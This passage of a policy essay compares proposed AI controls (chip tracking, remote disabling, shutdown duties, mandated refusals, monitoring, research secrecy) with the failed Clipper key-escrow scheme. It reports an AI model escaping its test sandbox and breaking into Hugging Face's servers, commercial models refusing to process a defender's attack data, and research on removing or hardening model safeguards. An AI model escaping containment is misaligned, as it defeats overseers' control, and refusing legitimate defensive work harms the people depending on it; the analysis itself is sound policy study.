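Chips give governments a hold on the training of new models, but a much weaker one on the use of existing models. Running a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. A cluster at the 12-million limit, working at only a tenth of its rated speed, could produce about a million tokens a second, or nearly 90 million answers of a thousand tokens each per day. The same cluster would need five months to train the model.

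Many more people can get the hardware for a single copy. About 20 chips can hold K3, and a criminal group could buy or rent that many without coming near any threshold in the rules. Costs are also falling fast. According to Gomes, Stanford's AI Index found that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

Nor do chip controls recall weights that a developer has published, or stop the chips already in China from working until they wear out.

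Chip controls are better suited to holding back a rival state than to keeping a dangerous model away from a small group. A gang that wants help with one attack needs one copy of a model, but an army or a national economy that wants millions of copies working at once needs enormous numbers of chips, and will continue to need them.

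## Do mandated AI safety mechanisms repeat the errors of key escrow?

A government can also require manufacturers to build a control into the product. For example, it might require a chip to report its location or a model to refuse certain requests. The United States proposed a similar control for encryption, the Clipper chip, in 1993, and opponents of built-in AI controls often cite its failure.

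### How Clipper worked

The government designed Clipper in response to a device AT&T announced in 1992, which plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed a substitute, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy a significant number of the devices. AT&T recalled the original version.

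The substitute was a tamper-resistant chip containing a secret cipher called Skipjack. Skipjack's 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possible values as the 56-bit standard, so outsiders would have found the cipher very hard to break. Each chip also had its own permanent key, which the government split into two shares. It gave one share to each of two agencies, and neither could work out the key from its share alone.

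A call went through these steps:

1. The two devices agreed on a new key for that call.
2. Each chip encrypted a copy of the call key with its own permanent key. It sent this copy ahead of the conversation, together with its serial number and a checksum, a short value for testing whether data is valid.
3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until this access field passed the test.
4. Police with legal authority recorded the call, read the serial number and asked both agencies for their shares. They could then recover the call key and listen.

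### Why Clipper failed

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested step 3 in 1994 on a related device that the NSA had given him. He found that the check was too weak to stop a user from making a false access field that the other chip would accept but that was useless to the police. The user could then use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government access.

The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the technology still met its basic goal and was voluntary anyway. This was partly right, because few callers would have bothered to forge the field, and the flaw didn't let strangers listen in. But people with something to hide from the police were the most likely to forge it, and if the scheme was voluntary, they could buy something else.

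Blaze doesn't think his paper killed Clipper. By the 1990s software could encrypt at almost no cost, and PGP was free. Clipper required special hardware, and AT&T, the only company that ever made a full product with the system, sold its device for more than $1,000. Customers also had to trust a cipher that outside experts couldn't examine. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy the device, because two American agencies would hold the keys to their calls.

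Blaze also examined whether losing escrow hurt the police. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 legal wiretaps reported for 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He explains that they could usually get the readable text from a computer at one end of the conversation. These figures cover only wiretaps, not seized phones, and they predate default encryption in popular messaging apps.

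### The case against key recovery

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examines what Clipper and the later key-recovery schemes had in common. Eleven specialists wrote it, including Blaze, Diffie and one of the inventors of RSA. It concentrates on the technical risks and leaves aside whether government access is desirable.

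Every key escrow scheme had to keep a store of extremely sensitive keys secure for years. Under the rules of the time, the holder also had to produce a key within two hours of a request, at any hour. More than 17,000 American police agencies might ask for one, and the holder had to check each officer's identity and court order before the deadline. Abelson and colleagues thought nobody knew how to build a secure system of that size. They pointed out that researchers had found weaknesses in most of the schemes proposed by then, including those designed by the NSA.

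The key store would also attract thieves and spies, since one break-in could expose many people's messages. Dishonest staff could abuse it without users finding out. Splitting each key, as Clipper did, reduced these risks, but it at least doubled the cost of holding keys, and someone still had to combine the pieces. Escrow also removed forward secrecy, in which two devices destroy the key when a call ends so that nobody can decrypt a recording of the call later. Escrow requires someone to keep the means of decrypting it.

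In 2015, after American and British officials asked for access to encrypted phones and messages, most of these specialists wrote "Keys Under Doormats" with several new colleagues. They repeated the warnings about complexity and concentrated targets. They also asked which governments would get access, because a company that opened its products to American police could expect the same demand from China.

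Together, the critics made four general objections to escrow. It adds complexity, concentrates valuable secrets in one place, makes foreign buyers distrust a country's products, and is easy for the people it targets to evade. How far these objections apply to AI depends on the mechanism.

### Location checks in chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from moving AI chips to China after a legal sale elsewhere. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

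A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

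The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept electronic tracking of chips, periodic inspections, or certificates from an American company that all its chips are accounted for. Electronic tracking uses "landmark" servers in known places. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that such a server sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server then measures how long the reply took.

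Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply, and a smuggler could delay that reply but not speed it up.

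The server can identify which chip answered and roughly where it is, but it doesn't receive the customer's data and can't give the chip instructions. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, claims that the method protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. That seems right about what a customer computes, but a complete record of how many chips each company has, and where, would still interest competitors and foreign spies.

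Smugglers can evade the location check by disconnecting the chips. Investigators would notice the missing replies and find the smuggling sooner, but the check wouldn't recover the chips, and the shell company that bought them might have disappeared by then. The check also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could still rent one in Malaysia.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Foster admits they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

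Nvidia already had a product, Fleet Intelligence, that did much of this. The software could show where a customer's chips were, and it was optional when the company described it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for some foreign data centres so that they could prove the location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips.

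TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, reads data about the chips without changing anything, and sends the data to Nvidia. Customers can inspect the code to see what it collects, whereas Clipper's cipher was secret. Nvidia hasn't said exactly how it will verify locations during an audit, so it is too early to judge how well the software resists a dishonest customer.

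### Disabling chips from a distance

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published the following month, Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company calls Clipper a policy and technical failure that showed the danger of such features.

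Nvidia slightly misdescribes Clipper's flaw. It says the flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software, but the one Blaze discovered let users of a hardware device evade government access. The stronger part of Nvidia's argument comes from the critics of key recovery, who warned that if one secret controls many chips, whoever steals it controls them too. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers.

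In its statement, Nvidia made an exception for optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "remote wipe". Fleet Intelligence fitted that description at first, but less well now that some customers have to run it. Even so, it only reports on the chips and can't disable them. The Chip Security Act wouldn't let officials disable a chip either, even one they knew smugglers had taken to China.

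Foster plans to go further next year by proposing that advanced processors need a licence to operate and that each one verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If the licences expired, the scheme would be much harder to evade than an off switch. A smuggler can block an off command by keeping the chip offline, but the chip would still eventually stop working if nobody renewed its licence.

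Honest customers would also depend on the renewals. If each chip renewed a thirty-day licence every night, a data centre could keep running through a licensing service failure of about four weeks, but a smuggled chip could also run for up to a month. With a one-day licence, a smuggled chip could run for at most a day, but a failure over a long weekend could stop every chip covered by the scheme.

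Requiring AI chips to have a licence to keep running is the AI mandate that most resembles key escrow. The licensing service would have to keep the secret key that signs the licences safe for years while using it constantly. Anyone who stole the key could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who disrupted the service for long enough could shut down computing at hospitals or banks. People would notice a shutdown quickly, whereas a thief who copied Clipper's keys could have listened to private calls without anyone knowing, but the shutdown would still do harm.

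Foreign customers would also have good reason to object, because they would depend on the American government's permission for as long as they used the chips, not only when they bought them. China's regulators summoned Nvidia merely because they suspected its chips had such a feature.

### A duty to be able to shut a model down

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have a "full shutdown" capability in place before training a very expensive model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

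The duty would have required little new technology for hosted models, because a company can stop a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. It might have made developers plan and rehearse a shutdown, which would help staff act quickly if a model were causing damage. It would not have required a master key held outside the company or given outsiders a new way into users' data.

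Foreign concern is mostly about who can order the shutdown. Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026), in *America Should Out-Open China*, cite a Reuters report on a cable in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to play down fears of AI "kill switches", and reply that it would be better not to have one. But any hosted model has a kill switch, because whoever runs the servers can turn them off. A foreign customer can avoid it only by running downloaded weights, and SB 1047 wouldn't have changed that.

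### Required refusals and filters

Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and many add filters, such as the classifiers on Fable 5. A government could make these safeguards compulsory. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues, writing for the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, say this would repeat the mistake of Clipper, because criminals would choose unrestricted tools while defenders had to work with restricted ones.

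Their example is an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. During a test of its hacking skills, an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated environment and broke into the site's servers. Hugging Face first used commercial models to investigate, but they refused to process the attacker's commands and code. The company finished the investigation on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

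The case shows that filters can hinder defenders and that a good open model makes them easy to bypass, but it is weaker evidence against filters in general. The companies had chosen these refusals themselves, and an attacker who relied on the same hosted models would have met them too. A filter could also let verified security teams through, as Anthropic's verification programme is meant to do, but the provider would then have to find out who its customers are.

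Filters don't create a central store of users' secrets, so that objection to escrow mostly doesn't apply. Evasion is a more serious problem, especially for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

SB 1047 would have required developers to vouch for the weights they released. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues in *Politicians can’t change math* that no developer can do this, because changing less than 0.1 percent of a model's numbers can completely change its behaviour. He compares the bill to making microwave manufacturers promise, under penalty of perjury, that their ovens will stay harmless after a stranger has rebuilt a quarter of each one.

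He would instead regulate harmful uses, or hold developers responsible only for unmodified models. Regulating harmful uses works best against people the police can find and punish. It does less to prevent an attack by someone who doesn't expect to be caught, or doesn't care.

Howard wrote in June 2024, when the bill still called for assurances backed by the threat of perjury. In August its sponsors dropped that threat and asked for "reasonable care" instead. His argument is very strong against a guarantee but weaker against a duty of care. A developer can't rule out every modification, but it can test how easily people can restore a dangerous ability, and decide whether to release the model.

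### Can safeguards survive modification?

Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo, as the cheap experiment that Gomes cites showed. The training changes the model's behavior at a fairly shallow level and usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

Some research tries to make a model's safeguards harder to remove through further training. "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards would survive them. The safeguards held up against hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, "On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" (Qi et al.) tested this method and another, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat the protection. A method may therefore look durable only because its inventors tried too few attacks.

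Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. They also resisted later training meant to restore the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of text, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand.

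That attack still takes little computing. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, it needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100 at 40 percent of its rated speed. Finding 300 million tokens of relevant text, and knowing how to use it, is probably a bigger obstacle. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. So filtering may stop a beginner who relies on what the model already knows, but it offers less protection against a skilled team with its own documents.

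This approach also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialised texts on pathogens without making a model much worse at office work. Removing the knowledge needed for cyberattacks is harder, because much of it is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks.

These methods can make misuse harder, but none of them gives the guarantee that Howard says is impossible. The added difficulty could matter a good deal if most would-be attackers have little skill, but very little if the main threat is a foreign intelligence agency.

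### Identity checks and monitoring of use

Hosted providers can also check who their customers are and watch for suspicious requests. They already use such methods against distillation, and a government could require the same methods against dangerous uses more generally. The stored records of customers and their requests are the closest parallel to key escrow here.

Monitoring a hosted model differs from key escrow because it uses access that the provider already has. Ordinary hosted models need the user's text in readable form to produce an answer. In a telephone call encrypted without escrow, only the two callers could understand the conversation, so escrow gave a third party access that nobody else had.

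But a mandate could make that access much more dangerous. If providers had to verify every customer's name and keep conversations for years, they would build a searchable record of what identified people had asked about their health, business plans and politics. Thieves, dishonest employees and governments would want it. A rule that let providers scan requests immediately and delete the harmless ones would avoid much of this risk, for the same reason that forward secrecy protects old telephone calls. But investigators couldn't go back to the deleted conversations when they discovered a new threat.

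People determined to misuse a model can use false documents, buy access from a reseller or download open weights. Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that the first two are possible on a large scale. Ordinary users wouldn't go to that trouble, so the records would be most complete for the people who gave the least cause for concern.

### Which objections carry over

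| Mandate | Added complexity | Concentrated target | Loss of trust abroad | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks in chips | Modest: the chip signs a reply and a server times it | Weak: the records show where chips are, not what users do | Some: China objected to tracking as well as disabling | Partly: smugglers can disconnect chips but can't fake a faster reply |
| Remote disabling of chips | High: every chip depends on a reliable licensing service | Strong: one secret key could authorise very many chips | Strong: owners need continuing American permission | Hard if licences expire; easy if a chip must receive an off command |
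| Shutdown of models the developer controls | Low: providers can already stop their servers | Weak: no new outside key | Strong, though hosted models have this problem without a mandate | Complete for copies held by others |
| Refusals and filters | Moderate: mistakes block legitimate work | Weak: no new store of user data | Some: foreign users get rules set in Washington | Difficult on a hosted model; easy with modified weights |
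| Identity checks and monitoring | High: providers must verify millions of people | Strong if providers keep names and conversations | Strong: an American company holds foreigners' records | Resellers, false identities and open models |

### Whose safety the mechanism reduces

Key escrow weakened the user's own protection. Someone who bought a Clipper telephone to keep a rival company from listening had to accept an extra means of decrypting the calls, which a thief or corrupt official could have used. Many AI safeguards instead limit what a user can do to other people. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the refusal makes neither the user's files nor the intended victim's less safe.

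Key escrow and mandated AI safety mechanisms can both be meant to stop people from using a technology to harm others. The government wanted escrow so that criminals couldn't use encryption to hide plans to do so. But escrow made everybody's messages less secure, whereas a filter or a location check can work without doing that. Clipper's failure is therefore not a good reason to reject all built-in controls on AI.

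The reply is that monitoring and remote disabling still create powers that a government or an intruder could abuse. A system that looks for questions about pathogens could look for ones about a protest if officials changed the list of subjects. A licensing service built to stop smuggled chips could cut off a newspaper or an ally during a trade dispute. In such cases, users may keep their secrets but would lose the use of equipment or a service that others can control. This reply is much weaker against a location check that can only measure distance, or a refusal that leaves no record.

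It matters who can use a mandated safety mechanism, as well as what the mechanism can do. Before police could decrypt a Clipper call, two agencies had to release their shares of a key. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Secretary was enough to cut off Anthropic's two best models worldwide. Congress could require a judge's approval before anyone disabled a chip or ordered a shutdown, with an exception for emergencies. This would slow officials down in most cases, and the exception would need limits to keep them from using it routinely.

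## Can AI research findings be kept from publication?

A researcher who knows a better way to train a model can explain the main idea in a conversation, without transferring any files or chips. The NSA faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing cryptographic ideas that the agency wanted to keep secret.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, sent the unofficial warning to the engineers' association in July 1977. Hellman had already asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman, recounts that Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that the university couldn't go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers himself that October, partly because a long court case would have been harder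 on them than on a tenured professor. The government took no action. The inventors of RSA had offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests.

The government had more power over inventors who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. In 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he violated the order. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal.

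Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Two NSA directorates opposed secrecy in this case, according to a declassified agency article that a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One official wrote that so much of the technique was already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate for operations disagreed, and Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, decided to "err on the side of national security".

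The Patent Office rescinded both orders after public protests. It withdrew Davida's in June 1978 and Nicolai's on 11 October, about a month after the journal *Science* reported his case, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

### The voluntary scheme

Inman first tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but Congress and the White House weren't interested. He then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, with nine members, including the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed.

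In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them appointed by the President's science adviser and two by the NSA's director. Nobody would have to take part or follow the advice.

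By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them, or roughly 4 percent, and all parties were satisfied with the resolution. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 percent of submissions (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*), so it objected to roughly 7 percent. We can't tell from either figure how many authors changed their text.

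Researchers accepted the scheme because it required little of them and the alternative looked worse. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists to expect a "tidal wave" of public outrage and restrictive laws if they refused to cooperate, according to a Washington Post report reposted in Gilmore's *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (1994). Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. *Hearing considers impact of secrecy proposals on science* (Science News, 1982) reports that some universities refused to take part.

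The scheme could do little to stop a determined opponent. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on fast software encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish, though the agency had no record of this. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. This broke no criminal law. Researchers abroad had even less reason to consult the NSA.

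Other people could also make the same discoveries. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, and American academics had independently discovered and published them by 1977. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review process lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as commercial uses of cryptography multiplied.

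One cryptographic secret did last for sixteen years. In 1974 IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. Two Israeli academics published it in 1990. It probably stayed secret that long because few people outside government were looking, and those who knew worked for organisations with good reasons to say nothing.

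### Nuclear secrets and Directive 189

The law that Inman wanted would have resembled the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear-weapons information secret from its creation. William Carey, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, opposed censorship of science in general but thought this exception had served American security "reasonably well", even though other countries had still built bombs. His reply appears alongside Inman (1982) in *Classifying Science*, where Inman himself notes that encryption differs in an important way because businesses buy it, unlike nuclear weapons.

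A bomb builder with a leaked design also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. AI falls between bombs and ciphers. A training method is of little use at the frontier without thousands of chips, but it has great commercial value, and far more people are looking for such methods than ever looked for bomb designs.

The government went further than voluntary review in some fields. Physics Today reports that the government used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. A National Academies panel then studied how American technology leaked to the Soviet Union and found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little.

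The Reagan administration adopted a clearer rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires controlling such research at universities and laboratories that receive federal funds for it, the funding agency must classify it. Otherwise, the results should stay unrestricted unless a statute restricts them.

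The directive gives good protection to a university group with a federal grant, but it doesn't protect a frontier developer's training methods, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

### Cheaper training, new abilities and hazards

The problems raised by publishing AI research depend on the type of finding. Some findings, such as mixture-of-experts designs, make training cheaper and so bring existing abilities within reach of more developers. Others, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, show how to produce a new ability. A third kind reveals a hazard, such as a way around a model's safeguards. Publishing this kind can help attackers immediately, but withholding it can leave developers unaware of a flaw that attackers may find for themselves.

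Computer-security researchers have a compromise for such flaws, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes as coordinated disclosure. The discoverer tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. This suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because the developer can't repair copies that have already been downloaded.

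### What AI companies publish

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version, citing the risk of fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already released their own version of the full model in August, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train.

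OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but described the method in a paper from the start, although GPT-2 is often cited as a precedent for withholding research. The students who replicated the model needed little more than the paper and some cloud credit.

Companies have since become more secretive about methods. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training compute, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that companies increasingly keep algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons. American frontier developers still publish safety tests and some research on how models work. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much more about their training methods, though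 not their full training data.

Companies may next keep whole models internal. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly said what they expected companies to do with models that can carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, but companies have a clear incentive to keep such a model internal, since they could use it to speed up their own work without showing rivals what is possible.

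### How long secrets last

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. The company disclosed that the model had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that its scores rose with more training and with more time to think, but it withheld the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek published R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Moonshot published a similar method the same day. OpenAI's chief research officer acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

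The four months count only from the first public clue, and the method was secret for longer than that. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project, then called Q*, that later reports linked to o1. Counting from those first reports, the method went unpublished for at least fourteen months.

A later case followed a similar timetable. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but neither published its full method. That November DeepSeek released the weights of a model that it said reached the same standard, with a paper on the method. The ability had spread in about four months, though DeepSeek may have used a different method, in which case the American companies' methods are still secret.

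Examples like these make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because outsiders can't count the methods that never got out. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looks for them indirectly, by comparing models' performance with the compute used to train them. It finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is specific to particular developers and concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some innovations may be useful only with one company's data, models and hardware, so a rival who learned of them might gain little.

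People also carry methods between companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements can protect specific information but not the expertise and general insights a researcher takes to a new job. It cites a survey by the recruitment company Randstad in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. If that rate held and everyone was equally likely to move, 56 percent of these workers would change jobs at least once within two years. The survey covers AI workers in general, and frontier developers may keep their staff longer.

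### What a method is worth

A method that halves the compute needed for a model is worth as much to a rival's training programme as doubling its chips. What matters is effective compute:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency of the method

The 50,000-chip cluster needs ten weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations. With a training method that is twice as efficient, it could train an equally good model in five weeks, or use all ten to train one that would previously have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Buying another 50,000 chips would provide the same gain for about $2 billion. Unlike a smuggled shipment of chips, the method can reach every developer in a country at once.

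This equivalence has limits. Chips are also used to run models for customers, and a method that reduces training compute doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run the model. The gain may also depend on scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites research finding that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Suppose a method makes no difference at 10²² operations, but its advantage grows by a factor of 1.26 with each tenfold increase in compute. Its advantage would be a factor of 1.6 at 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 at 10²⁶. A rival short of chips would therefore gain less from stealing the method than the leader gains from using it.

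One such secret also wouldn't preserve a lead for long. Efficiency is usually estimated to triple each year, which halves the compute needed for a given result about every seven and a half months. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the models it studied. That is about twelve doublings, so a method worth one doubling is useful but seldom decisive. The study finds that better methods matter most below the frontier, where they let everyone, including people who want to misuse existing abilities, achieve those abilities with less compute.

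### The price of secrecy

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and cryptographers have tried to design systems that way since. Hall and colleagues argue that AI developers should learn from this, because hidden systems get less outside checking and can give their makers a false sense of security. The argument is convincing for safeguards. The inventors of the first tamper-resistant training methods published them, which let outsiders find weaknesses within months.

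The argument that public scrutiny improves security is much less convincing for a method that makes training cheaper. A lock should survive inspection, but the purpose of keeping a training method secret is to stop others from using it, and publication defeats that purpose however well designed the method is.

Secrecy can still slow safety research, because outside researchers can't study a training method they haven't seen, and companies may repeat each other's mistakes. In the 2026 interviews, researchers who expected companies to keep powerful models internal were more likely to worry about oversight and a lack of outside scrutiny. A few companies would also hold both the best methods and most of the chips, so governments and competitors would depend on what those companies chose to reveal.

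Inman later changed his mind about which danger was greater. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had adopted encryption more slowly than he had feared, and that if he faced the choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make it available to protect companies' information. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak security causes. AI research could also help defenders, though a method for training more capable models helps attackers more directly than a cipher does.

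### Ways of keeping findings back

Company secrecy is the easiest option because it already exists and raises no free-speech problem. Inman complained in 1982 that academics accepted publication limits from corporate sponsors but resisted them from the government. But companies protect profitable secrets, which aren't always the dangerous ones, and their security may be poor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that securing algorithmic secrets gets less attention than securing weights. Algorithmic secrets are also harder to secure, since limiting outgoing traffic can delay the theft of a 2.1-terabyte file but not of a one-page description.

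Voluntary review would work poorly for AI as a whole. Wallerstein thought the cryptography scheme depended on a tiny field, a technically expert agency and very few troublesome papers. NeurIPS, a single AI conference, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Reviewing a few narrow subjects at the leading companies would be more manageable, because so far fairly few people do frontier training. But those companies already withhold their most valuable methods, so reviewers would mostly see less important papers.

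The government can also attach conditions to research money. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation that publishing the work that Rivest and Adleman, two of the inventors of RSA, had proposed would harm national security. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but required him to hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a different version. The NSA had earlier reviewed and approved the grant that led to RSA, because Rivest's proposal was too general to show what would come of it.

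Such conditions would not cover most frontier AI research, which private companies pay for, and they could burden universities. Congressional Research Service (2003) explains that research loses its exclusion from the export rules if the government reviews the results for sensitive information before publication. A university that agreed to a review might then need a licence to share the work with its own foreign students.

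Licensing technical knowledge would be the most far-reaching option. It would cover private exchanges between colleagues as well as publications, and a company might need permission before a foreign engineer could read about its training methods. China's draft of October 2026 covers training methods, but the American control on closed weights did not. The United States had 5,915 patent secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2020 fiscal year, but such orders can't cover methods that companies keep as trade secrets, because companies don't apply for patents on them.

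*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that restricting ideas would rarely work for long and would invite abuse, so governments should reserve it for extremely narrow and dangerous subjects. That seems right for training methods, which many people are looking for and whose uses are mostly lawful. The case for restriction is stronger for a finding that directly helps someone make a weapon and has little other use. Even then, officials would have to tell researchers what they may not publish. If officials were vague, they would deter harmless work, but rivals could use a precise list to work out where to look, which may be why the NSA wouldn't give Hellman one.

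## Does the risk of catastrophe justify controls that encryption did not?

Restricting a finding that helps someone build a weapon is easier to defend than restricting one that makes training cheaper. Many supporters of AI controls extend this reasoning to whole models. They can accept that the encryption controls did more harm than good and still want strict controls on AI, because they think AI could do far more damage than encryption.

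Encryption could hide the plans of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but it couldn't teach anyone to make the nerve gas sarin. In 1995 the cult's members released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult also encrypted computer files, which investigators later read, according to Denning and Baugh (1997), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people who work on biological risks cite Aum because they fear AI could make such attacks easier.

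The argument for stricter controls has four premises:

1. Encryption mainly conceals and protects information.
2. A capable AI model can itself help someone cause mass harm.
3. A larger possible harm justifies more costly controls.
4. The controls would reduce that harm.

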